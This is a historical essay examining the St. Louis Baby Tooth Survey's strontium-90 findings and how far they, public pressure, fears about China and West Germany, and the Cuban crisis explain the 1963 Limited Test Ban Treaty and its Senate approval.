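Louise Reiss, a physician at the city's health department, ran the survey from its start in December 1958. She wanted 50,000 teeth a year. She called on school superintendents, librarians and dentists. Volunteers, most of them women, handed out forms through schools, libraries and later drugstores. Parents returned the completed form with the tooth, and the child received a button with the words "I Gave My Tooth to Science".

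Children's television programmes promoted the survey, and the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week. Letters addressed only to "Tooth Fairy, St. Louis" reached the office, and one child wrote, "that will be fifty cents, keep the teeth". In one month in the spring of 1960, the volunteers received 10,000 teeth.

Volunteers put each tooth in a numbered envelope, clipped the envelope to its form and telephoned the family if anything was missing. A dentist then noted the state of the root and any cavities or fillings. The researchers grouped the teeth by the child's date of birth, home and feeding (breast or bottle), and by the type of tooth. The type mattered because different teeth form at different times. About a third of an incisor's crown forms before birth, when the mother's body filters out most of the strontium, but only a twentieth of a second molar's crown forms then.

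The St. Louis chemists pooled teeth from similar children because a single tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure. Rytomaa's *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963*, a similar study in Finland, reports 73 samples made from 2,662 teeth, or about 36 teeth per sample. If St. Louis teeth were the same size as those in Helsinki, one from a child born in 1951 would have produced one or two strontium-90 decays an hour, while Rytomaa's detector picked up about 12 stray counts a minute. Pooling gave reliable averages but could not show how much strontium-90 any particular child had absorbed.

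A commercial laboratory in New Jersey, Isotopes Incorporated, made the first measurements. In 1961 a new laboratory opened at Washington University's dental school, where the chemist Harold Rosenthal did the later work. Its radiation counter sat behind steel from a First World War battleship, because steel that old was free of fallout.

The Public Health Service paid for most of this, beginning with a grant of $197,454. The federal government was therefore helping to measure how much fallout from its own nuclear tests had reached the children of St. Louis. The Danforth Foundation and a local leukaemia charity also gave money.

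### What the teeth contained

Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. She had 20,439 teeth from 1959 and 1960. Her main finding was that teeth and bones formed at the same time contained strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could measure teeth instead of bones. She also found that children born in late 1954 had roughly three times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in late 1951.

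Rosenthal and his colleagues followed in April 1963 with results for children born up to 1957. According to Rytomaa's summary, they found that breast-fed children had 25% less strontium-90 than bottle-fed ones, a difference Reiss had not seen. The later increases in the table come from a 1966 paper that Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Study* cites, a 1969 paper that Alvarez and Mangano cite, and Rosenthal's review of the work.

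| Published | Children born | Strontium-90 (picocuries per gram of calcium) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | Late 1951 to late 1954 | 0.188 to 0.588 | 3 times |
| April 1963 | 1949 to 1957 | 0.18 to 2.56 | 14 times |
| 1966 | 1947 to 1958 | Up to about 3.5 | More than 30 times |
| 1969 and after | 1950 to 1963 | Up to 10.6 (incisors) and 14.6 (second molars) | 20 to 80 times |

The St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Harvard University research revives use of decades-old famous St. Louis Baby Tooth* (2021) and many others give a figure of 50 times, which is in the middle of the last range. It is a fair summary, but it depends heavily on the starting year because the early levels were close to zero. Alvarez and Mangano describe a sevenfold rise between 1951 and 1957, but the rise is twice as large when measured from 1949.

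A 50-fold increase from almost zero can still leave only a small amount. The highest St. Louis average was about a seventh of the level accepted in the American review of 1956, though it was above the 10 picocuries per gram that had raised concern in the British review.

Rosenthal combined his figures for how much strontium-90 passes from the diet to a fetus (0.18) and to a bottle-fed baby's teeth (0.8) to predict the level in a tooth from the level in milk. In an incisor, 0.32 of the crown forms before birth, when the mother's diet has 1.6 times the level in milk, and 0.68 forms afterwards, when the baby's diet is nearly all milk:

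0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.64

An incisor should therefore contain about 64% as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as the milk of the time, and Rosenthal measured 63%. The match is less impressive than it looks, because he chose the 0.8 as a reasonable value between two others. Still, strontium-90 in the teeth closely followed the level in milk for more than a decade, as fallout rose and fell. Anyone with the milk figures could have estimated the strontium-90 in the teeth fairly well seven years before they fell out.

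Researchers in Canada, Japan, Germany, Denmark, Italy, Czechoslovakia and Finland also took up Kalckar's idea. For children born in 1957, average strontium-90 levels were 1.5 picocuries per gram in California, 2.0 in Toronto and Helsinki, 2.8 in St. Louis, and 3.4 in east Texas and New Orleans. St. Louis did not have the highest levels in the United States, and some of the highest anywhere were in Italy and the Faroe Islands. In Helsinki the level rose from 1.8 for children born in 1956 to 6.8 for those born in 1963. This increase was smaller than in St. Louis, but levels in both cities rose sharply after the tests of 1961 and 1962.

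### Whether the results persuaded Kennedy

American, Soviet and British negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July 1963, and their governments signed it on 5 August. By then CNI's scientists had published only the table's first two sets of results, which covered births up to 1957. Children born in 1963 began losing their baby teeth around 1969. When Rytomaa submitted her paper in December 1970, she believed nobody had yet published figures for these children.

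Other claims about the survey have similar problems with dates. The Missouri Encyclopedia says that CNI announced a thirty-fold increase in 1963, shortly before the treaty, but that figure matches the 1966 paper. The largest increase in the April 1963 paper was about half as big. The encyclopedia also suggests that the survey contributed to Eisenhower's halt to testing, but he offered that halt in August 1958, four months before the survey began.

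Kennedy could have known about the earlier results. Reiss's son remembers answering the telephone in the spring of 1962 and hearing the president ask for his mother, according to UNC Gillings School's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand* (2021). He was recalling his childhood decades later, though a child would probably remember a call from the president. American atmospheric tests resumed that spring, so the call, if it happened, did not immediately change Kennedy's mind.

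In another account, the results reached Kennedy through his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Alvarez and Mangano write that Wiesner discussed them with the president, but they cite no source. History News Network and PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage to Americans’* use nearly identical sentences to say that information went to Wiesner, and neither cites a letter or memo. The claim can't be traced back further than these articles, which were written long after everyone involved had left office. Alvarez and Mangano also quote a well-known anecdote in which Kennedy learns that rain brings fallout down and looks sadly out of the window for several minutes. The anecdote is good evidence that fallout troubled him, but it doesn't involve the tooth survey.

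Wiesner had probably heard of the survey, since it was famous and the government was paying for it. But milk measurements gave him better information on current fallout. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk peaked in June 1963, the month before the negotiators finished, and that peak could not have been detected in shed baby teeth until years later.

The website of the current Harvard study, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth*, goes further and says that Kennedy cited the findings when he signed the treaty. CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022) quotes him on "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". The quotation doesn't mention teeth or St. Louis, and fears about strontium-90 in bone were already common before the survey began collecting teeth.

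### Eric Reiss's testimony

Louise Reiss's husband, Eric, was a professor of medicine and also belonged to CNI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* says that he presented the tooth results to the Senate in support of the treaty. He did help write a statement for Congress, dated 21 August 1963, but it was on a different subject.

Blumenthal, Commoner and six colleagues (1963) wrote that statement about iodine-131 from the Nevada tests. They set aside the risk from worldwide fallout because CNI had already testified about it, and they included no measurements of teeth. *Local Fallout*, the version that CNI published in its own journal, has the same subject. Reiss may have mentioned the teeth when he spoke, but they were not the subject of the testimony. CNI was addressing a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that was looking into radiation standards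 and protective measures, as the title of the committee's *Fallout, Radiation Standards, and Countermeasures* (1963) indicates. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the hearing on the treaty separately.

The statement charged that the AEC had not worked out how much radiation children would receive by drinking milk from cows that ate contaminated grass. After each Nevada test, the AEC had measured radiation from the ground and the air and compared it with the safety limits for radiation from outside the body. CNI used 189 of the AEC's own readings, from 31 tests, to calculate a high and a low thyroid dose for a child who drank fresh local milk. In 15 cases, even the low dose was over 100 rads (1 gray). CNI estimated that about one in 285 children exposed to that dose might develop thyroid cancer. Families could have avoided most of the danger by drinking powdered milk or milk from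 elsewhere for a few weeks, but CNI knew of no warning to do so before the summer of 1962.

Some of CNI's dose estimates were probably too high. For an infant in St. George, Utah, CNI calculated between 110 and 735 rads from a single test in May 1953. Simon and colleagues later estimated 30 rads from all the tests together for a girl there who was about two at the time and drank commercial cow's milk. But CNI was right about the route of exposure and the AEC's mistake.

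This was a weak argument for the treaty. CNI reported that at least seven underground tests had also leaked fallout, but the treaty left underground testing legal. In its statement, CNI asked for better monitoring and medical checks on the people exposed, and did not mention a ban in its conclusions.

### The letters to the Senate

John Gilster, who worked on the teeth with Rosenthal, told Medical Xpress (2009), "We were given credit for stopping nuclear testing." The survey may well deserve some credit, but for its effect on parents rather than on the president.

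Commoner made this case in a 1997 interview that Alvarez and Mangano quote. He recalled that the Senate was full of cold warriors and that most people expected it to reject the treaty. Then letters poured in, many from parents who hated the thought of their children growing up with fallout in their bodies. He thought the parents impressed the senators less with their fear than with their knowledge, because "they knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain why it was dangerous.

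The survey was well suited to producing such letters because parents who took part had to think about when their child was born, what milk the child had drunk, and why a scientist might want to know. Many wrote to CNI for advice, including one whose doctor had claimed that freezing milk would halve its strontium-90. The survey also involved many families. Harvard's researchers estimate that about 100,000 surviving teeth came from some 35,000 children, or nearly three teeth each. At that rate, the full 320,000 teeth would have come from about 110,000 children, though many of them sent their teeth after 1963.

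The publicity also reached people far from St. Louis before there were any results. In April 1960, 19 months before Reiss's first paper, *Newsweek* told its readers that any child there with a wobbly tooth was "a person of consequence", and asked whether such children would get cancer. The seven-year delay rules out the 50-fold result as a cause of the treaty, but the tooth collection itself made strontium-90 a household subject from the first year.

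But Commoner was describing his own campaign 34 years later, and he gave no count of the letters. The senators also heard from people with more influence over their votes than parents in Missouri. The Federation of American Scientists lists the secretaries of state and defence, the chairman of the AEC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff among the witnesses who supported the treaty. In Graham's polls, few people gave fallout as their reason for wanting a ban. The survey probably won the treaty some votes or made some easier to cast, but it seems very unlikely that the Senate would have rejected the treaty without it.

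### Exposure and illness

The survey measured strontium-90 in children and did not study whether it made them ill. Later accounts can obscure this. The St. Louis Beacon mentions the teeth alongside a national rise in childhood cancers, and a January 2009 article in Medical Xpress says the survey had established an early apparent link between fallout and health problems. But Rosenthal wrote in his review that the biological effects of such levels were unknown.

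Yvonne Logan, who took over the collection from Reiss, said the group had wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years. They never did, because they could not measure single teeth accurately enough to tell which children had absorbed more strontium-90. The grants ended in 1970, and the remaining teeth went into storage.

In 2001 staff at Washington University found about 100,000 of the baby teeth in shoe boxes, still attached to their cards. The university gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a small group led by Joseph Mangano that mainly studies nuclear power stations. The group sent health questionnaires to the donors of 6,340 teeth. In 2011 Mangano and his colleague Janette Sherman published a comparison of 20 baby incisors from men who had died of cancer by the age of 50 with 40 from men who were healthy at that age. All the men were born between 1958 and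 1960 and had been bottle-fed in St. Louis. The teeth of the men who died had more than twice as much strontium-90, a statistically significant difference.

Strontium-90 is very unlikely to have caused the cancers. By Edward Lewis's 1957 estimate, the 3.5 picocuries per gram in children born in St. Louis in 1958 would raise the risk of leukaemia by less than 0.4%. If the risk is that small, men who died of cancer should have had almost the same average as healthy men, and finding the difference would take an enormous study. For the teeth of the two groups to differ twofold, strontium-90 would have to be far more dangerous than even the critics of testing thought. Because the result is based on only 60 teeth, it is more likely to come from chance, errors in measuring single teeth, or a difference in how the two groups entered the study. According to Alvarez and Mangano, nobody has tried to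 repeat it.

*Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus et al., 2023) uses the survey's measurements to estimate how many Americans fallout had killed. The estimate depends on an assumed risk for each unit of strontium-90, which cannot be determined from the teeth. It is therefore open to the same dispute about low doses that Libby and Pauling had in the 1950s.

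The surviving teeth may prove more useful for other questions. In 2019 Marc Weisskopf of Harvard won a five-year federal grant to study how metals absorbed early in life affect later health, using 1,000 of the teeth. His team has been tracing the donors, who were born between 1946 and 1965. By the time of the team's first newsletter, a little over 5,000 had joined, and *Psychological Medicine* had accepted the first paper. The donors fill in health surveys and take memory and thinking tests, and the team has begun asking some of them for blood, water and toenail clippings.

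## Why the 1963 treaty was signed

The United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962, and fifteen months later it agreed to stop for good. Historians still disagree about why. Wittner's *Looking Back* emphasises the citizens who campaigned against testing. Others emphasise the fear that China and West Germany would get nuclear weapons, relief at having avoided war over Cuba, or the convenience of a ban that needed no inspectors. There would probably have been no test ban in 1963 without the fallout evidence, although the Senate had other reasons to approve the treaty. The evidence also helps to explain why the treaty banned some tests and allowed others.

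### Testing resumes

On 3 September 1961, two days after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere. Each country would monitor the others with its own instruments, so none would have to admit inspectors. Khrushchev rejected the proposal within a week, though he accepted a very similar ban less than two years later.

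By then Kennedy had already ordered underground tests. Burr and Montford quote his explanation to Adlai Stevenson, now his ambassador to the United Nations: "What choice did we have? They had spit in our eye three times." He had wanted the first American explosion to be bigger than the first Soviet one, which was about 100 kilotons, but the AEC could manage only 2.6 kilotons at such short notice.

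Kennedy took longer to approve atmospheric tests. In October the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, advised him to approve them while the Soviets were still testing, because protests would be worse if he waited. The AEC planned to limit the fission in its bombs to reduce the fallout. Kennedy hesitated for months, and when he approved the series he wanted the AEC to leave one Nevada test until the end, because people might photograph its mushroom cloud. The four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese.

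The new tests prompted Dagmar Wilson, a children's book illustrator in Washington, to start the protest group Women Strike for Peace with a few friends in September 1961. On 1 November, two days after the Soviet Union's 50-megaton explosion, women in about 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for the day to demonstrate against both countries' tests. The organisers counted 50,000 women, but later estimates are much lower. The women's main concern was milk, and Higuchi describes how activists in these years put contaminated milk and children at the centre of the argument. Higuchi also describes how American and British officials lost more of the public's trust by refusing to take countermeasures.

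Kennedy noticed the public's concern about fallout. In January 1962 he told a national conference on milk that he was having milk served at every White House meal. That month he also told reporters that he had seen the women picketing outside in the rain and considered their message received. He still resumed atmospheric tests three months later.

### The dispute over inspections

Both governments still said they wanted a comprehensive ban. Underground tests are hard to tell from small earthquakes, so American officials wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union each year. For a long time they asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the tremors they expected to be unable to identify.

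The chance of catching a cheat depends heavily on the number of inspections. Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and the inspectors choose sites at random. With 20 inspections, they have a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five. With eight the chance is 35%, and with three it is 14%. Real inspectors could have used intelligence reports to choose better sites, but they might also have visited a test site and found nothing.

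American scientists also worried that a country could deliberately hide its tests. Albert Latter, who had written with Edward Teller about the risks of fallout, worked out that a bomb exploded in a very large cavity would shake the ground much less than one packed tightly in rock. To muffle a 10-kiloton explosion this way, a country would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, or a cube 100 metres on each side. The physicist Robert Bacher, who reviewed the idea for the government in 1959, doubted it was practical but could find nothing wrong with the theory.

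The Air Force made the problem look worse still by greatly overestimating the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists correctly disputed its figures, but the Air Force's work was so secret that American experts took several years to find the mistake. When better data arrived in 1962, the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections a year.

Khrushchev had refused all inspections since late 1961. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied saying this, and his interpreter supported him. According to Wittner, Khrushchev had already persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three, so he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

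Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five inspections a year, but the Soviets would not go above three, and the gap lasted through the spring of 1963. Neither leader could easily compromise. Any treaty needed two thirds of the Senate, and conservatives in both parties were already attacking the existing American position as too weak. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, and admitted in his memoirs that he also worried they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." His suspicion was reasonable, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. The Soviets had also just caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who was giving the Americans and British details of Soviet strategic forces.

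Even if the negotiators had agreed on the number of inspections, they would still have had to settle how the inspections would work. Burr and Montford doubt that those talks would have produced a comprehensive treaty.

### Cuba and the American University speech

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to nuclear war. Afterwards, both leaders wanted to reduce the danger. They wrote to each other privately, and Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who led SANE, was one of the people who carried messages between them.

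Cousins was going to Moscow on behalf of Pope John XXIII, who wanted better relations with the Soviet government. Before he left, Kennedy asked him to tell Khrushchev that a test ban would be a good way to improve relations with the United States. Cousins spoke with Khrushchev for more than three hours that December, and Khrushchev wrote his letter about inspections five days later. When the talks stalled, Kennedy sent Cousins back. In April 1963 Cousins spent six hours at Khrushchev's country house trying to convince him that the quarrel over the number of inspections was an honest misunderstanding. Khrushchev eventually accepted this, but said Kennedy had to make the next move.

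Cousins urged Kennedy to give a speech offering the Soviet people a new relationship, and he wrote a draft of it. Kennedy's speechwriter used part of the draft in the president's address at American University in Washington on 10 June. Kennedy announced that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow and that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing, a promise quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet government broadcast the whole speech in translation and let its newspapers print it, according to the JFK Library. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

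The reaction in Washington was more mixed. Press' *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963) reported that Craig Hosmer, a Republican on the congressional atomic energy committee, complained about "going hat in hand to Moscow".

### Ten days in Moscow

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He had rejected such limited bans since 1959. This time he also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the two military alliances in Europe.

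Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, an experienced diplomat whom Khrushchev knew, and Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham. Harriman's instructions of 10 July were to try first for a comprehensive ban, with wide discretion to accept a limited one. He was also to keep the non-aggression pact separate, explore how the two countries might stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and find out what Khrushchev thought about China.

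Khrushchev effectively ruled out a comprehensive ban at the first meeting, on 15 July. He now refused to allow even one inspection, and said that a Western promise not to spy reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, recalled that his colleagues telephoned the Soviet geophysicists they knew and got no answer. The geophysicists were the experts on underground tests, so this was another sign that the Soviets did not intend to discuss a comprehensive ban.

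Harriman, Hailsham and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, spent much of the remaining time on how a country could leave the treaty. The Americans wanted the right to withdraw if China tested, and the Soviets were thinking of France. Gromyko refused to mention nuclear explosions in the clause, perhaps because it would look as if Washington was pressing Moscow to deal with China. They agreed to allow withdrawal over "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty. They initialled the text on 25 July, and the three countries' foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

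### The case for public pressure

Any account that gives the protesters credit for the treaty has to explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev ignored them in 1961 and 1962. Wittner argues that the movement influenced governments over many years, by making testing a public issue and limiting what leaders could do without losing votes or allies. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Linus Pauling, rather than to the government's own arms control experts.

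American records show that officials often worried about opinion abroad. In April 1958 John Foster Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth the "moral isolation of the United States", and warned that the country could lose allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain. Kennedy expected a very bad reaction abroad when his advisers first discussed new tests in 1961. Khrushchev did not have to answer to voters, but he told the negotiators in Moscow that a ban on the three kinds of test would satisfy world opinion. He objected to an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which the AEC wanted for projects such as digging a canal, because he thought the world would not understand it.

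The public argument about fallout also appears in Kennedy's *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (26 July 1963). He listed four benefits: less tension, less fallout, fewer countries with nuclear weapons, and greater security for the United States. On fallout, he granted that the number of children with cancer or leukaemia might look small compared with natural hazards. "But this is not a natural health hazard," he said, "and it is not a statistical issue." Willard Libby had defended the tests in 1957 by comparing fallout with natural radiation. Kennedy rejected this comparison and added that the tests polluted other countries' air without their knowledge or consent.

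Higuchi gives the fallout explanation more weight than most Cold War historians do. In his view, the test ban began as a measure against the arms race and by 1963 had become a "dual-purpose initiative" against pollution as well. The text of the treaty supports him. Its preamble lists ending radioactive contamination of the environment as an aim, and a treaty meant only to limit weapons would not have needed a rule about debris from underground tests crossing borders.

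Hamblin, in *Environmental Legacy of the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, is less convinced that concern about contamination led to the treaty, because both countries tested so heavily just before it. Governments that considered contamination intolerable would hardly have set a record for tests in 1962. But they may still have cared about it once they had finished the tests they most wanted. Higuchi points out that Soviet scientists, like the Americans before them, were learning to test underground. Both sides therefore gave up much less by banning atmospheric tests.

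Polls are a bigger problem for the fallout explanation, at least in the United States. A week before the Moscow talks, Harris (1963) reported in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* why people favoured or opposed an agreement with the Soviet Union.

| Position | Main reason or condition | Share of the public |
|---|---|---|
| In favour without conditions | Find a way to end tests | 16% |
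| | End the risk of atomic war | 11% |
| | Cut fallout | 10% |
| | Stop world suicide | 6% |
| | Halt the cost of testing | 4% |
| In favour with conditions | If Russia keeps its word | 11% |
| | Only with inspection | 11% |
| | If on American terms | 4% |
| Opposed | Russia will break it | 15% |
| | The United States can't be weak | 2% |
| Not sure | | 10% |

One person in ten gave fallout as the main reason, which fits the other polls that Graham studied. Fallout probably had somewhat more influence than that, since some of the 16% who simply wanted to end the tests must have disliked them because of fallout. Still, more people talked about war or whether they could trust the Soviets. When Harris asked about Kennedy's decision to test after the Soviets did in 1961, 82% approved, and only 4% opposed it on health grounds.

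Cousins was more important to the negotiations than almost any other private citizen, and Kennedy gave him one of the original signed copies of the treaty. He had this role because of fallout, since he had become prominent by leading an organisation that campaigned against tests. But in Moscow he was an envoy for the president and the pope, and the talks were about trust between the two governments, so his role doesn't show that Khrushchev changed his mind because of fallout.

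### China and West Germany

In March 1963, with the talks deadlocked, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still had any hope of an agreement. His reply is one of the best pieces of evidence about his motives, because he did not yet have a treaty to promote. He said he kept trying because he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975, which he called the greatest possible danger (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He mentioned contamination only after that, beginning with the words "I am not even talking about", although he added that every test affected later generations.

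China was Kennedy's main concern. Its leaders had decided in the mid-1950s to build a bomb, and American officials discussed ways to stop them, including military action. On 1 August 1963 Kennedy described China as potentially a worse menace than any since the Second World War (Realtime1960s, 1963). He hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China not to test, and that the Soviet Union might help.

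The Soviets worried more about West Germany. The United States was proposing a fleet of nuclear-armed ships jointly run by several European allies. Kennedy's officials thought this would satisfy any German wish for nuclear weapons, but the Soviets thought it would bring Germans closer to having them. American analysts had suggested in 1958 that the Soviets saw a test ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb. West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was furious that nobody had consulted him about the treaty, but his government signed it.

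Khrushchev also had a quarrel with China. While Harriman was in Moscow, Soviet leaders were holding bitter talks there with a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping, and the Chinese saw the test ban as a move against them. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a party that the treaty would let the Soviet Union call China to account when China first tested a nuclear weapon. When the CIA briefed the Joint Chiefs on 30 July, it attributed Soviet policy to the wish to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, the quarrel with China, and the hope of a calmer Europe that would allow cuts in military spending. Burr and Montford's summary of the briefing does not list fallout among the Soviet motives.

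This explanation fits what the leaders wanted better than what the treaty could do. Nobody could make China sign, and the CIA's deputy director for intelligence had told the government in October 1962 that China would carry on and that the Soviets were unlikely to be able to stop it. Khrushchev ignored American hints about joint action and argued that the Chinese would become more restrained once they had the bomb. Kennedy also hinted that the United States might help France with nuclear technology if it gave up atmospheric tests, but President de Gaulle would not accept the conditions.

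A limited treaty was also a weaker barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons than a comprehensive one, because a new nuclear power could legally test underground, although that was harder and more expensive. Kennedy's arms control agency had concluded in February 1963 that even a comprehensive ban would do little on its own to stop the spread, but that it might make other measures easier. Some of his advisers had similar doubts about an atmospheric ban but thought it "worth a try."

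Public concern about fallout made the treaty more useful to the Soviet Union against China. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only country refusing to cooperate on "this highly emotional subject". After nine years of argument about fallout in fish, milk and bones, people in most countries regarded atmospheric tests as a threat to their health, so the Soviet Union could expect them to blame China for refusing to sign. A refusal would not have embarrassed China if people had thought of the tests as a technical military matter.

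### The wish to ease tension after Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis best explains the treaty's timing. Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on a test ban before the crisis, but had a treaty within nine months of it. Both described the treaty as a step towards better relations. The communiqué of the Moscow talks, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, calls it an "important first step toward the reduction of international tension". When Kennedy spoke about the treaty on 26 July, he put this benefit first and spent much longer on it than on fallout.

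However, the crisis did little to change Americans' views on a test ban. Graham finds that they still favoured a mutual agreement and distrusted the Soviet Union as much as before. Fear of war did rise, but the leaders' own fear probably mattered most. Khrushchev recalled that the two most powerful nations had faced each other with their fingers on the button.

But relief at avoiding war could have led to many different agreements. Two weeks before Khrushchev's speech in East Berlin, the two governments agreed to set up a "hotline", a direct link for communicating quickly in a crisis. It addressed the problem they had just had in Cuba much more directly than a test ban did. Khrushchev also wanted his non-aggression pact, and Kennedy said they might next discuss measures against surprise attack. The test ban had the advantage of being nearly ready. Diplomats had been negotiating it since 1958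 and had draft treaties, and the public inside and outside both alliances already knew what it was.

Fallout prompted most of that preparation. Vannevar Bush and Thomas Murray had proposed a halt to testing before the Lucky Dragon incident, without success. If the tests had produced no fallout, Kennedy would still have feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and he and Khrushchev would still have wanted to act after the Cuban missile crisis. They might have chosen a treaty aimed directly at the spread of weapons, like the one the same three governments signed in 1968, but a test ban in the summer of 1963 seems unlikely.

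This judgement is counterfactual, and someone who gives more weight to Kennedy's worries about China could reasonably disagree. Kennedy had, after all, favoured a test ban since 1956. But public concern about fallout was already high by then, so his early support can't show what he would have thought without that concern.

### Why it left out underground tests

Some supporters of banning only atmospheric tests were not worried about fallout. In January 1959 John McCone, Lewis Strauss's successor as chairman of the AEC, suggested such a ban as a way to keep testing underground. Dulles said it was politically impossible, because the Soviets would break off the talks and the United States would get all the blame. Eisenhower offered Khrushchev something similar that April. Macmillan had objected that any permitted tests would leave a loophole for countries that wanted their first bomb.

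By 1963 diplomats had failed for nearly five years to settle the dispute over inspections, and the limited ban appealed to both sides because it let them drop the dispute. Tests in the air were easy to detect from far away, and American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost immediately. Kennedy therefore said on 26 July that the treaty banned "only those tests that we ourselves can police", and that it needed no control posts, inspectors or international organisation. Khrushchev got a ban without foreign inspectors on Soviet territory.

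The difficulty of detecting some tests is a very good explanation of why the treaty was limited, but the limits don't match what instruments could detect. The treaty bans tests in space, although Kennedy admitted that tests millions of miles away might go unnoticed, at least until the United States built a system to watch for them. It also allows very large underground explosions, which are much easier to detect than small ones. In December 1959 Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American negotiators, had suggested banning underground tests above 100 or 150 kilotons as well as all tests in the atmosphere. In July 1963 the negotiators settled for a simpler treaty with no limit on the size of underground tests.

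Military interests help explain why the treaty allowed underground tests. The American weapons laboratories wanted underground tests of many sizes, and the Joint Chiefs would not have supported a treaty that stopped them. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy in 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. A few days after the talks, McNamara defended the treaty to Adenauer, saying it would leave the United States with nuclear technology that the Soviets could never obtain.

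Doing without inspectors made a treaty possible, but it gave the two governments little reason to ban atmospheric tests. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April 1963 that the United States needed to test in every environment to stay ahead. Fallout gave the governments a reason to sign, because the main complaint against the tests was that they contaminated children's milk. Underground tests normally keep their debris in the ground, so the governments could remove that complaint and continue developing weapons, though this made the ban a modest achievement as arms control.

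Graham thinks the campaigners chose the wrong argument and were partly responsible for the failure to get a comprehensive ban. In his account, they helped obscure public support for a mutual agreement, and Kennedy learned of that support only after he had decided to accept a limited ban. Better polling might have encouraged Kennedy to accept three inspections in early 1963, but it would not have changed the position of Khrushchev, who refused even one that July. The Harris poll also showed that some of the public support was conditional on inspection.

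A simpler version of Graham's complaint is harder to dismiss. If the public objects to a weapon mainly because its tests spread fallout, governments can satisfy the public by stopping the fallout. A movement that had persuaded people to fear the weapons themselves would have had more reason to reject the treaty. Cousins hoped the end of testing would begin general disarmament, but the argument that reached the most households was about strontium-90, and the treaty dealt with that problem.

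### Why the Senate approved it

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the 66 needed for a two-thirds majority.

In August 1963, Gallup asked whether the Senate should approve the agreement, and 61% said yes, 18% said no and 21% had no opinion, according to the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Harris had found even stronger support for an agreement in early July, before anyone knew its exact terms. These polls contradict some accounts that make the vote sound much more precarious. Common Dreams (2013), for example, reports that 80% of the public opposed the treaty in August, and that Kennedy then set out to change their minds with a campaign that Cousins coordinated.

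The gloomier story may have begun with the letters reaching Congress. According to many accounts of the campaign, early mail ran about 15 to 1 against the treaty. That is compatible with the polls, because people write to senators when they feel strongly, and in early August the treaty's opponents were better organised than its supporters. Barry Commoner remembered letters from parents who could spell "strontium 90", but these may well have come later in the campaign. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the letters mentioned fallout.

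Kennedy spoke as if the treaty could fail in the Senate. On 7 August he told the leaders of the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins had helped to form, that they had a very tough job. Cousins planned the campaign with White House officials and debated Teller on television several times. But NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* had reported on 29 July that officials expected at least 80 votes and perhaps 83, with about 20 senators firmly opposed. Neither statement is conclusive, since the officials may have wanted to sound confident and Kennedy may have wanted the volunteers to work hard. Still, the final count was almost exactly what the officials had predicted before the campaign got going.

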